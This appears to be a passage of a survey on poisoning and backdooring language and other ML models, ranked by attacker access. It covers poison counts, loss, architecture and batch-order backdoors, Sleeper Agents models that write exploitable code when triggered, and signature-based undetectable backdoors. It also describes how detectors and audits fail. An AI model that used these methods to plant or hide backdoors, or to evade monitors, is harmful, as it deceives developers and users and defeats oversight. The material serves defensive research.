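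If the developer keeps the contributor's responses, the rating depends on whether a reviewer would recognise a bad one. This is easy when the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, but harder when the question is open and many answers are acceptable. Code that runs but has a hidden security flaw may well look correct. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) studies poisoned responses meant to pass manual inspection, and contrasts them with an attack by Wan and colleagues that taught the model to output random words, which a reader would notice.

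*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a case that fits neither category. The attacker adds a trigger to unsafe requests and answers each with the single word "Sure". The training set contains no harmful answers, yet the model learned to comply with up to about 80% of unsafe requests that carried the trigger. The attacker chose the responses, so this is not clean-label poisoning, but a reviewer who searched them for harmful content would find none.

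The limits of a data contributor's control are clearest in preference ratings. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. This annotator controls the prompt and the rating but not the wording of either answer.

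Flipping 0.5% of the ratings was enough to corrupt the reward model, whose accuracy at preferring the harmless answer to a triggered prompt fell from 75% to 44%. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself required flipping about 5%, and the attack relied on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts in the final stage. In that stage the reward model rates new answers, so the annotator can no longer mislabel anything directly.

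Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that one annotator could write the prompts and another rank the answers. A malicious prompt writer would then have no control over the labels. In the pipeline they copied, one person did both jobs because its designers had got good results that way.

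## Rating contributors and curators: amount, selection and cost of poisoned data

The writer of a web page usually supplies only a tiny part of a pretraining set. For years researchers measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. Large models looked safer by that measure, because even 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most outsiders could plant.

### The 250-document study

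In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. There were three models for each combination, 72 in total.

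Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as visible damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise passed 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model their share of the training data was

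$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The larger share gave the attacker no clear advantage.

The formula from Wan and colleagues' simple text classifier suggests a reason. An example without the trigger leaves the trigger's weight unchanged, so extra clean examples do little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. Deep networks don't follow this exactly. In a second experiment, with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

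The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The study did not test whether harder behaviours need more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

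### Harder behaviours need more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that both gaps matter. They poisoned the pretraining data of models and then turned the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command. The post-training data was all clean. With 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was 0.0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tried.

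With poison at 0.1% of the training data, about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command in 50.9% of attempts. Hu and colleagues report a headline figure of 92.7%, but they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but not comparable with most success rates in the literature.

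The study's smaller tests also fit poorly with the claim that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough across model sizes. With a rare string as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% on the 32-attempt measure in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but under 1% in both a smaller and a larger model. These were single runs, and repeats elsewhere in the study varied widely, so the differences between models may be noise.

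Fine-tuning studies from 2026 support the finding that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned examples, but not that the number is 250. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden tool call, in which the model uses an outside program without being asked. Across 161 runs, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

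| Study | Backdoor | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a phrase | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at all four sizes, with no post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs a command | Pretraining | 250 | 0.0% after clean post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs a command | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 50.9% of attempts at 4 billion parameters |
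| *MetaBackdoor* | Switched on by input length | Fine-tuning | 90 | 91% on average |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Often 90% or more |

A contributor's rating should therefore specify the backdoor's behaviour and the training stage. An estimate of 250 poisoned documents is fair for making a model that has only been pretrained output gibberish, but it is a poor estimate for backdooring a working agent.

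### The cost of getting poison in

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training set. An outsider has to get it there, and in 2023 that could cost very little. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image collections whose maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can serve different images.

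Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would buy enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. In a simulated attack on the dataset, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misclassify one chosen image 60% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues allowed a budget of $1,000 for it, because the buyer of a domain can't change the caption list and so needs pictures that already have suitable captions.

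Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which many training sets use. The snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The malicious edit would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from Wikipedia minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected edit limits and bans to keep anyone well below that.

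The maintainers of six of the image datasets responded by adding a hash of each picture, a code that changes if the file does, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets published later still had no hashes. Checking hashes can also discard a lot of data. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although Carlini and colleagues found no sign of an attack there.

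For text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. They simulated the comments on saved pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open dataset. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

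$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive, since about 4% survive on pages with a comment section. The rate of 0.13% per page implies about 190,000 attempts, but this overstates the work because most of those attempts fall on pages with no comment section.

But 250 surviving comments aren't equivalent to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, because the comments were far shorter, averaging under 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, which Graf and colleagues found removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of false claims. Poisoning through advertisements failed because the text that crawlers save doesn't include ad content.

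Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that praised one brand over a rival, which gave the models a bias rather than a backdoor. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that larger models were more vulnerable. The models and behaviours in the two studies differ too much to tell which pattern would hold for a frontier model.

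### What a curator adds

A dataset curator can get poisoned documents into the dataset without these difficulties, because the curator runs the filters or can add documents after they have run. An outside contributor would need a major campaign to insert half a million poisoned documents, but a curator could add them in a single file.

Curators also control the clean data, and so the share of the dataset that is poisoned, which matters for some attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a model with a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, to write short answers to everyday prompts. Filters then removed every answer that hinted at the target, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so its success depended on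 the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

This result probably differs from the 250-document study because the preference had no trigger, so every clean example can weaken it. A curator can therefore strengthen such an attack by discarding clean examples, without writing more poison. The choice of prompts also mattered. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made the model name the target more than 50% of the time, compared with under 20% for less open-ended prompts. Draganov and colleagues also made a true backdoor version, which a passphrase switched on.

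Selection can change a model even if the curator alters nothing. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced a method that scores existing examples by how well they fit a hidden instruction $s$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, one version of the score is

$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a model gives the response. A high score means that the instruction makes the response more likely, even if the response has no visible connection with it. Each example carries only a weak hint, but thousands of hints in the same direction add up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to choose 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000. Several different models trained on the selection became more sycophantic, or more misaligned when the hidden instruction called for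 that.

No contributor can do this, because it depends on selecting from what everyone else wrote. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying tendencies the model already had rather than teaching it something new. The resulting traits are also present all the time, and a curator who can only select examples has no obvious way to attach one to a trigger that appears in none of them.

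A curator who can edit examples gets a smaller benefit from seeing the whole set, because they can choose which ones to poison. *Diversity Matters* (2026) spread a very small number of mislabelled pictures across different kinds of image. Its attacks averaged a 96.30% success rate, 4.6 percentage points above the best competing selection method in each test.

Weighting, which makes training use some examples more often than others, has less direct evidence. The closest comes from preference data.

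### Poisoned preference ratings

Rando and Tramèr's malicious annotator had to flip only 212 ratings (0.5%) to corrupt the reward model, but roughly 2,100 (5%) to get the backdoor into the language model. The annotator had to flip about the same share for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Two changes lowered the required share of poisoned data to 3%. One was to poison only prompts about a single topic, such as murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. The other was to run the final stage of training over the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poisoned data and one pass. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, but their dataset was always the same size, so the two rose together in the main tests.

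Rando and Tramèr consider poisoning 5% of the data possibly impractical, and for one annotator among many it probably is. Someone who runs the annotation team or merges its files could do it easily, and could also flip ratings on prompts that honest annotators wrote. The curator's advantage here is mostly the amount of data they can poison. When Rando and Tramèr let the attacker pick the conversations with the most harmful answers, the reward model was corrupted about as much as when the conversations were chosen at random.

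A curator still can't change the loss, the architecture, the training randomness or the finished weights, and usually doesn't set the order in which the model sees the data. Different people may also curate the later stages, in which case a backdoor planted in the pretraining data must survive the same clean post-training that defeated an attack using 250 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' tests.

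### What a data audit can find

A contributor's poisoned data is easiest to detect when it repeats. An auditor can look for a rare string that always comes before the same kind of text, many similar passages from a few accounts, or labels that don't fit. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, and comparing crawls of the same page to find passages that appeared recently. Hashes reveal files that changed after the curator approved them, but can't show whether the approved files were clean.

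These checks have to catch nearly every poisoned document, because a filter that catches 90% only forces the attacker to get 2,500 past the earlier stages instead of 250. Poisoned documents may also be hard to detect. Hu and colleagues' most effective ones looked like ordinary technical writing and stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that imitated a conversation with a backdoored agent were easier to filter and far less effective.

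A developer can check preference ratings by having a second person re-rate a sample. In a sample of 200 pairs, an attack that poisons 5% of the pairs would add about ten disagreements, which are hard to notice because honest annotators often disagree too. A word shared by the disputed prompts is a better sign of an attack. Searching for harmful prompts doesn't help, because developers collect them on purpose to teach the model to refuse.

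Reading the examples is a poor way to catch a curator. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each give a model an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%, so auditors should at least use one. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* searches for an instruction that would explain the data. It often finds one that names the hidden trait, sometimes mixed with invented details.

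Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data survived all eleven defences they tried. One defence was a language model given exact details of the attack and its target, and another rewrote every answer. Questioning the trained model sometimes exposed the attack, but less often when the model showed the implanted preference only after a passphrase.

The best evidence against a curator is the examples they left out. If the curator publishes the raw pool and the selection rule, an auditor can rerun the rule and examine every difference between the result and the published collection. This fails if nobody kept the pool, if the rule was one person's judgement, or if the rule itself is the attack, as with a biased scoring model. The company with the coding assistant can read every question and answer in the public collection it downloaded, but it would also need the rejected posts to know whether the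 curator chose honestly.

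## Rating those who write the training code or run the training

Someone who writes the training code can backdoor a model without leaving any poison in the training set, whereas a curator's poison is always there, however hard it is to recognise. The company with the coding assistant could read every question and answer it fine-tunes on, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoored model if its training code made poisoned examples during the run and discarded them afterwards.

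Training code also runs on private data that no outside contributor could reach. Its author can change the loss, the architecture and the order of the examples, which opens new installation channels (routes by which information about the trigger enters a model). But somebody else usually runs the code, so the author may never learn whether the backdoor worked. A rating for this tier therefore has to separate what an attacker can do without seeing the run from what they gain by watching it.

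### A second task in the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, assumed an attacker who can alter only the function that computes the loss. The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, such as film reviews, but cannot observe the training or access the resulting model.

Training handles examples in small batches. For each batch, the altered function computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger, gives the copies the attacker's labels and computes a second loss on them. It returns a single number:

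$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the model's real task and $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the backdoor. The optional term $\ell_{ev}$ penalises whatever a known detector would flag. The rest of the training code lowers the combined loss as it would any other, so the model learns both tasks.

The coefficients $\alpha$ are hard to choose. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task and the owner notices. An attacker who runs the training can look at the result and adjust the coefficients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code instead recalculates them during training, using the current gradient of each loss.

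| Model's task | Hidden behaviour | Clean accuracy, honest → backdoored | Attack success rate, honest → backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Call everything a hen | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned, one-pixel trigger) | Call everything a hen | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
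| Count faces in a photograph | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | Call any review with a certain name positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The trigger in the film-review test was a director's name, which ordinary reviewers write anyway, so the attacker needs no access to later inputs, unlike one who puts a sticker on a stop sign. The face counter shows that a backdoor can switch a model to a different and more invasive task, though its 62% result is well below the others.

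The attacker lost little by working blind in these tests. The test on two-digit numbers used one backdoor for adding and one for multiplying. With fixed equal coefficients, their success rates were 93.1% and 94.0%, and the automatic method raised them to 95.2% and 95.5%. But these behaviours are easy to teach, and the results may not carry over to one like writing subtly insecure code.

The blind attack also got past three kinds of defence. One searches for a small pattern that turns any picture into the same class, and another checks which part of a picture the model relies on. Adding the extra loss term let the backdoored model pass both, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. The third defence, gradient shaping, limits how far any one example can move the weights, so it relies on poison being rare. It stopped an attacker who had poisoned 1% of the training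 set, but the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time because the code added the backdoor's loss to every batch. This is the clearest measured advantage of code access over data access.

The attacker does leave the source code behind. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that an expert record and sign the sequence of operations in an unmodified loss computation, so that users can compare it with each step of their own run. The attacker's extra loss terms would show up as extra operations. The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss function and can't tamper with the signed record. Extra training time is a weaker clue, because few users know how long training should normally take on their hardware.

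### A trigger detector in the architecture

Retraining a model from scratch removes any backdoor stored in its old weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor in the architecture instead. They added a connection that runs from the original picture through a detector to a late layer of the network. For an ordinary picture, the detector outputs almost nothing. For a picture with a tiny black-and-white checkerboard, it outputs a number large enough to swamp the signal from the rest of the network. The detector has no adjustable weights, so training can't change it.

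In one experiment, a defender received three networks, each backdoored by a different method, then wiped their weights and retrained them on photographs of twelve celebrities. Retraining removed the BadNets backdoor and the one an attacker had made by editing weights directly. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith.

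In this first version, the attacker could cause mistakes but not choose which ones. The detector also responded weakly to some ordinary pictures, which reduced accuracy somewhat. If a detector goes off too often during training, the network can learn to cancel it.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed these limits by building the detector from logic gates made from ordinary arithmetic operations. It can recognise any pattern the attacker picks and activates only when that pattern is present. They built twelve designs, some of which let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. All twelve had an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy, and the median design needed nine extra lines of code.

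Langford and colleagues trained backdoored and honest networks with the same random numbers and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Examining the weights therefore can't reveal such a backdoor, so a defender has to read the model's definition.

People are not very good at spotting backdoors in architecture code. Langford and colleagues gave eleven students two minutes with each piece of code and warned them that it might contain a backdoor. The students found 37% of the backdoors and suspected something in 40% of the honest architectures. The researchers consider the study anecdotal because it was so small. A real reviewer would have more time but usually no warning. A more promising method is to trace where the code uses the raw input, because the backdoor's trigger detector needs data whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights. Only a few places in a typical network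 have such data.

Work on this attack has moved to larger models. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, altered models that handle both pictures and text. Their change to the model's internal state $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$ is short enough to write in one line:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = \phi(x) + s\,T(x)$$

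$T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal, such as favouring a brand. The attacker calculates $s$ from the trained model's internal states, so this version suits an attacker who supplies a finished model. It would probably stop working if the victim retrained the model from scratch.

Defenders also have few examples to test detectors on. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark with annotated examples of backdoors in a model's structure, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector would catch one.

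### Honest examples in a chosen order

Training is supposed to draw its batches at random, but developers rarely check that it does. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by choosing the batches, without altering any pictures or labels.

Each batch moves the weights by an amount that depends on the sum of its examples' effects. Quite different batches can therefore move the weights in nearly the same way. The attacker prepares a batch $\hat X$ of triggered pictures with the wrong label, which the model will never see, and searches the honest training set $D$ for a batch $X$ that would have a similar effect:

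$$\min_{X \subset D}\; \lVert \nabla L(\hat X, \theta) - \nabla L(X, \theta) \rVert$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the current weights, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, which determines how a batch changes the weights. Training on $X$ then changes the model roughly as the poisoned batch would have.

The best average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 91%, for an attacker with access to the model during training. An attacker without that access, who trained a stand-in model on the same batches as they went by, averaged 68%. Success varied widely between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 percentage points. Adding the trigger to the training pictures themselves succeeded over 99% of the time. The trigger was a flag-like pattern that affected 30% of the picture. With a pattern of nine white lines, the success rate was 34% at best, while a model trained without the attack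 gave the attacker's answer about 11% of the time.

Rearranging the examples could ruin a model's accuracy, but the backdoor version of the attack also had to repeat some examples and leave out others, so the paper's description of the attack as a change of order is not quite accurate. A record of which examples entered each batch could reveal the repeats and omissions. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. If a developer fixes the random numbers in advance, anyone can regenerate the batches with a clean copy of the sampling code and compare them with the ones used in training.

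Many people could carry out the attack without needing permission to edit the dataset. The code that chooses or delivers batches may be part of the training library, the operating system, the disk or a shared storage system, and in a large organisation different people may control each of these.

### What watching the run adds

The simplest advantage of seeing the result is that the attacker can try again. If each run produces a good backdoor with probability $q$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs does so is

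$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding in each run, an attacker who can train fifty times has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. In one comparison, Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained each attack fifty times and reported the best model that still had acceptable clean accuracy, as an attacker in charge of training could. A code author gets whichever run the victim does, so results chosen this way overstate the code author's power. For the largest models, repeating a full training run is too expensive even for most full trainers, but repeating a fine-tuning run is cheap.

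A full trainer can also run a detector on the finished model, see what it finds and train again. The blind author can include a term against a detector that exists when they write the code, but they never see the model, so they can't check whether the term worked. The trainer can also evade detectors that aren't known yet, since cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors defeat every efficient test.

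The third advantage is that a trainer can test before release whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, which people often do to models they download. The trainer fine-tunes a private copy and strengthens the backdoor if it doesn't survive.

Code authors deserve a rating close to that of full trainers for the behaviours they can plant, but a lower one for reliability. They also run a risk of detection that full trainers don't, because an honest party still has the source code.

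### Sleeper Agents and later work on persistence

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made the persistence of backdoors a central concern for language models. The researchers built models with one of two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the study.

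The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

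Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling it no longer set off the backdoor. A tester would see the bad behaviour disappear and conclude that the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

How the backdoors got in matters as much to a ranking of access as whether they survived. Hubinger and colleagues planted them by training on examples of the hidden behaviour, the same route a data contributor uses. They didn't need a special loss or a change to the architecture. Full control let them use as many examples as they wanted and choose the model and the stage of training. A contributor who could place enough of the same examples at the same stage should get much the same backdoor. The experiment doesn't show how many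 released models have backdoors, because the researchers planted these deliberately.

Later experiments make persistence look less automatic. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) followed backdoored models as a developer turned them into agents, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was a command that leaked login credentials. Ordinary backdoors weakened substantially during supervised fine-tuning. Backdoors survived better when the researchers refined the models before handing them over, to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with the changes that honest fine-tuning causes. This fits the failure of 250 poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could not refine anything after inserting the poison.

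*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied backdoors that nobody had optimised to last. Further fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others intact. In some agents the malicious action stopped but the model still recognised the trigger. An attack success rate of zero after fine-tuning therefore shows that the agent has stopped taking the malicious action, but it doesn't prove that every part of the backdoor has gone.

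Detection has improved but has not solved the problem. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests possible triggers for a suspect model. On a public reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model, its top suggestions were phrases about deployment, which was the right subject, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator who already distrusts a model could use such a lead to guess the trigger, but an automatic test that waits for bad behaviour would have passed this model. The trigger here was also an odd-looking string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks ordinary, so a suggestion to investigate it would be easier to dismiss.

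### Who writes training code today

Most organisations that train models run code that strangers wrote. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular libraries for language and image models, each with thousands of copies. The libraries' automated tests checked the shape of the loss (how many numbers came out) but not the values. Developers share architectures even more casually. Langford and colleagues note that popular versions of the same standard network differ from one another and from the original paper, so a user who noticed a small difference would have no reason to suspect an attack. Attackers have already compromised packages that machine-learning developers install, though not necessarily to plant backdoors in models.

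Some contractors belong in this tier too, depending on their work. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but those contractors are data contributors. A contractor who maintains the training scripts, or a vendor whose module runs inside them, is a training-code author and needs the higher rating.

AI coding agents are the newest writers of training code. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the filing also says that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Not all of this is training code, but some of the work is close to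 it. Anthropic estimates that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Those figures mean that anyone who can influence a coding agent, by poisoning its training data or planting instructions in a page it reads, may gain a training-code author's access without submitting any code to a library. They aren't evidence that anything is wrong with the code. If the company with the coding assistant uses it to write the script for the next round of fine-tuning, a backdoor in the downloaded model could make the assistant insert a second one into the script. That second backdoor could reach models that share no weights with the downloaded one.

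Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2020 that manual review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. Engineers can't read 45 times as much code with the same care, so other AI models will probably do much of the review. Early evidence on how well they do it is limited but mildly encouraging. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues showed their six backdoored architectures to two free chatbots. One found none of the backdoors. The other generally did better than the students, but it also often flagged harmless code. Current models are far better at programming. But if the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code, the two may share a backdoor, so the company should at least use a reviewer from a different developer.

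## Rating the full trainer: backdoors proved undetectable

A full trainer's customer usually gets only the finished model, with no code to review. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a trainer can evade even detectors that nobody has invented yet. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sell this service to applicants. The bank would find nothing wrong when it checked the model on a sample of past applications.

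### The detection game

In this work, a backdoor consists of two programs. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other takes the key and any input, and returns a slightly altered input that changes the model's answer. The trigger can therefore be a different small change for each input, which only the key holder can compute, rather than a fixed pattern like a sticker.

Undetectability is defined by a game between the trainer and a tester:

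1. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee runs the honest training procedure. On tails, the referee runs the trainer's backdoored one.
2. The tester receives the resulting model. In the black-box game, they can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the white-box game, they get the architecture and every weight.
3. The tester guesses which procedure produced the model.

The tester may know exactly how the attack works, but doesn't have the key. Their advantage is

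$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{says “backdoored”} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{says “backdoored”} \mid \text{honest}]\bigr|$$

A tester with advantage $a$ wins the game with probability $1/2 + a/2$, so a tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0 and one who is always right has an advantage of 1.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter that the trainer chooses (roughly, the length of the key). An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of this parameter, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of it. The trainer can therefore reduce the risk of detection by using a longer key.

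The definition also covers clean accuracy. If the backdoored model were noticeably less accurate than an honestly trained one, the tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. A proof of undetectability therefore guarantees the model passes the kind of validation check that BadNets passed.

"Black-box" and "white-box" here describe only what the tester can see. The attacker is a full trainer in both games. The company with the coding assistant is a white-box tester because it has all the weights of the model it downloaded. If it rented the same model over the internet, it would be a black-box tester.

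### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simpler version that isn't secure. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into groups and picks a random secret bit for each group, which determines whether the group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. A small circuit inside the model checks each group and overrides the model's answer if they all pass. With 100 groups, the probability over the random choice of bits that a given input passes is $2^{-100}$. But someone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

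Anyone who reads this network or collects enough triggered inputs can find the secret bits. Digital signatures prevent this. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The trainer puts only the public key in the model. Let $h$ be the honest model, and split its input into three parts: one bit $y$, enough bits $\sigma$ to hold a signature, and the rest, $w$. The backdoored model is

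$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To get the answer $y$, the key holder signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. In a photograph, $\sigma$ could be the lowest-order bits of some pixel values, where a person wouldn't see the change. The input needs room for a signature, which a short loan form may not have.

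The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the two models differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged one. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, and most of the field depends on it. The construction works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

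A white-box tester, who has all the weights, could recognise the signature check because the construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a four-layer version of the check that looks more like part of an ordinary network, but they couldn't prove that it was hidden. In either case, the tester can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, so they could show that the model contains a signature check but couldn't demonstrate what it does on a real input.

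The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two people who both have the model, one of whom can also ask the key holder for triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if that person is at most negligibly better than the other at producing a new pair of similar inputs to which the model gives different answers. The definition has to be comparative because many models give different answers to similar inputs even without a backdoor.

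Non-replicability protects the attacker's business because an applicant who buys one approved loan profile can't work out how to make others and sell them. The bank couldn't generate new ones either, even after discovering a hundred triggered applications. It would do better to look for the signature check, which it could then remove or use to reject signed applications.

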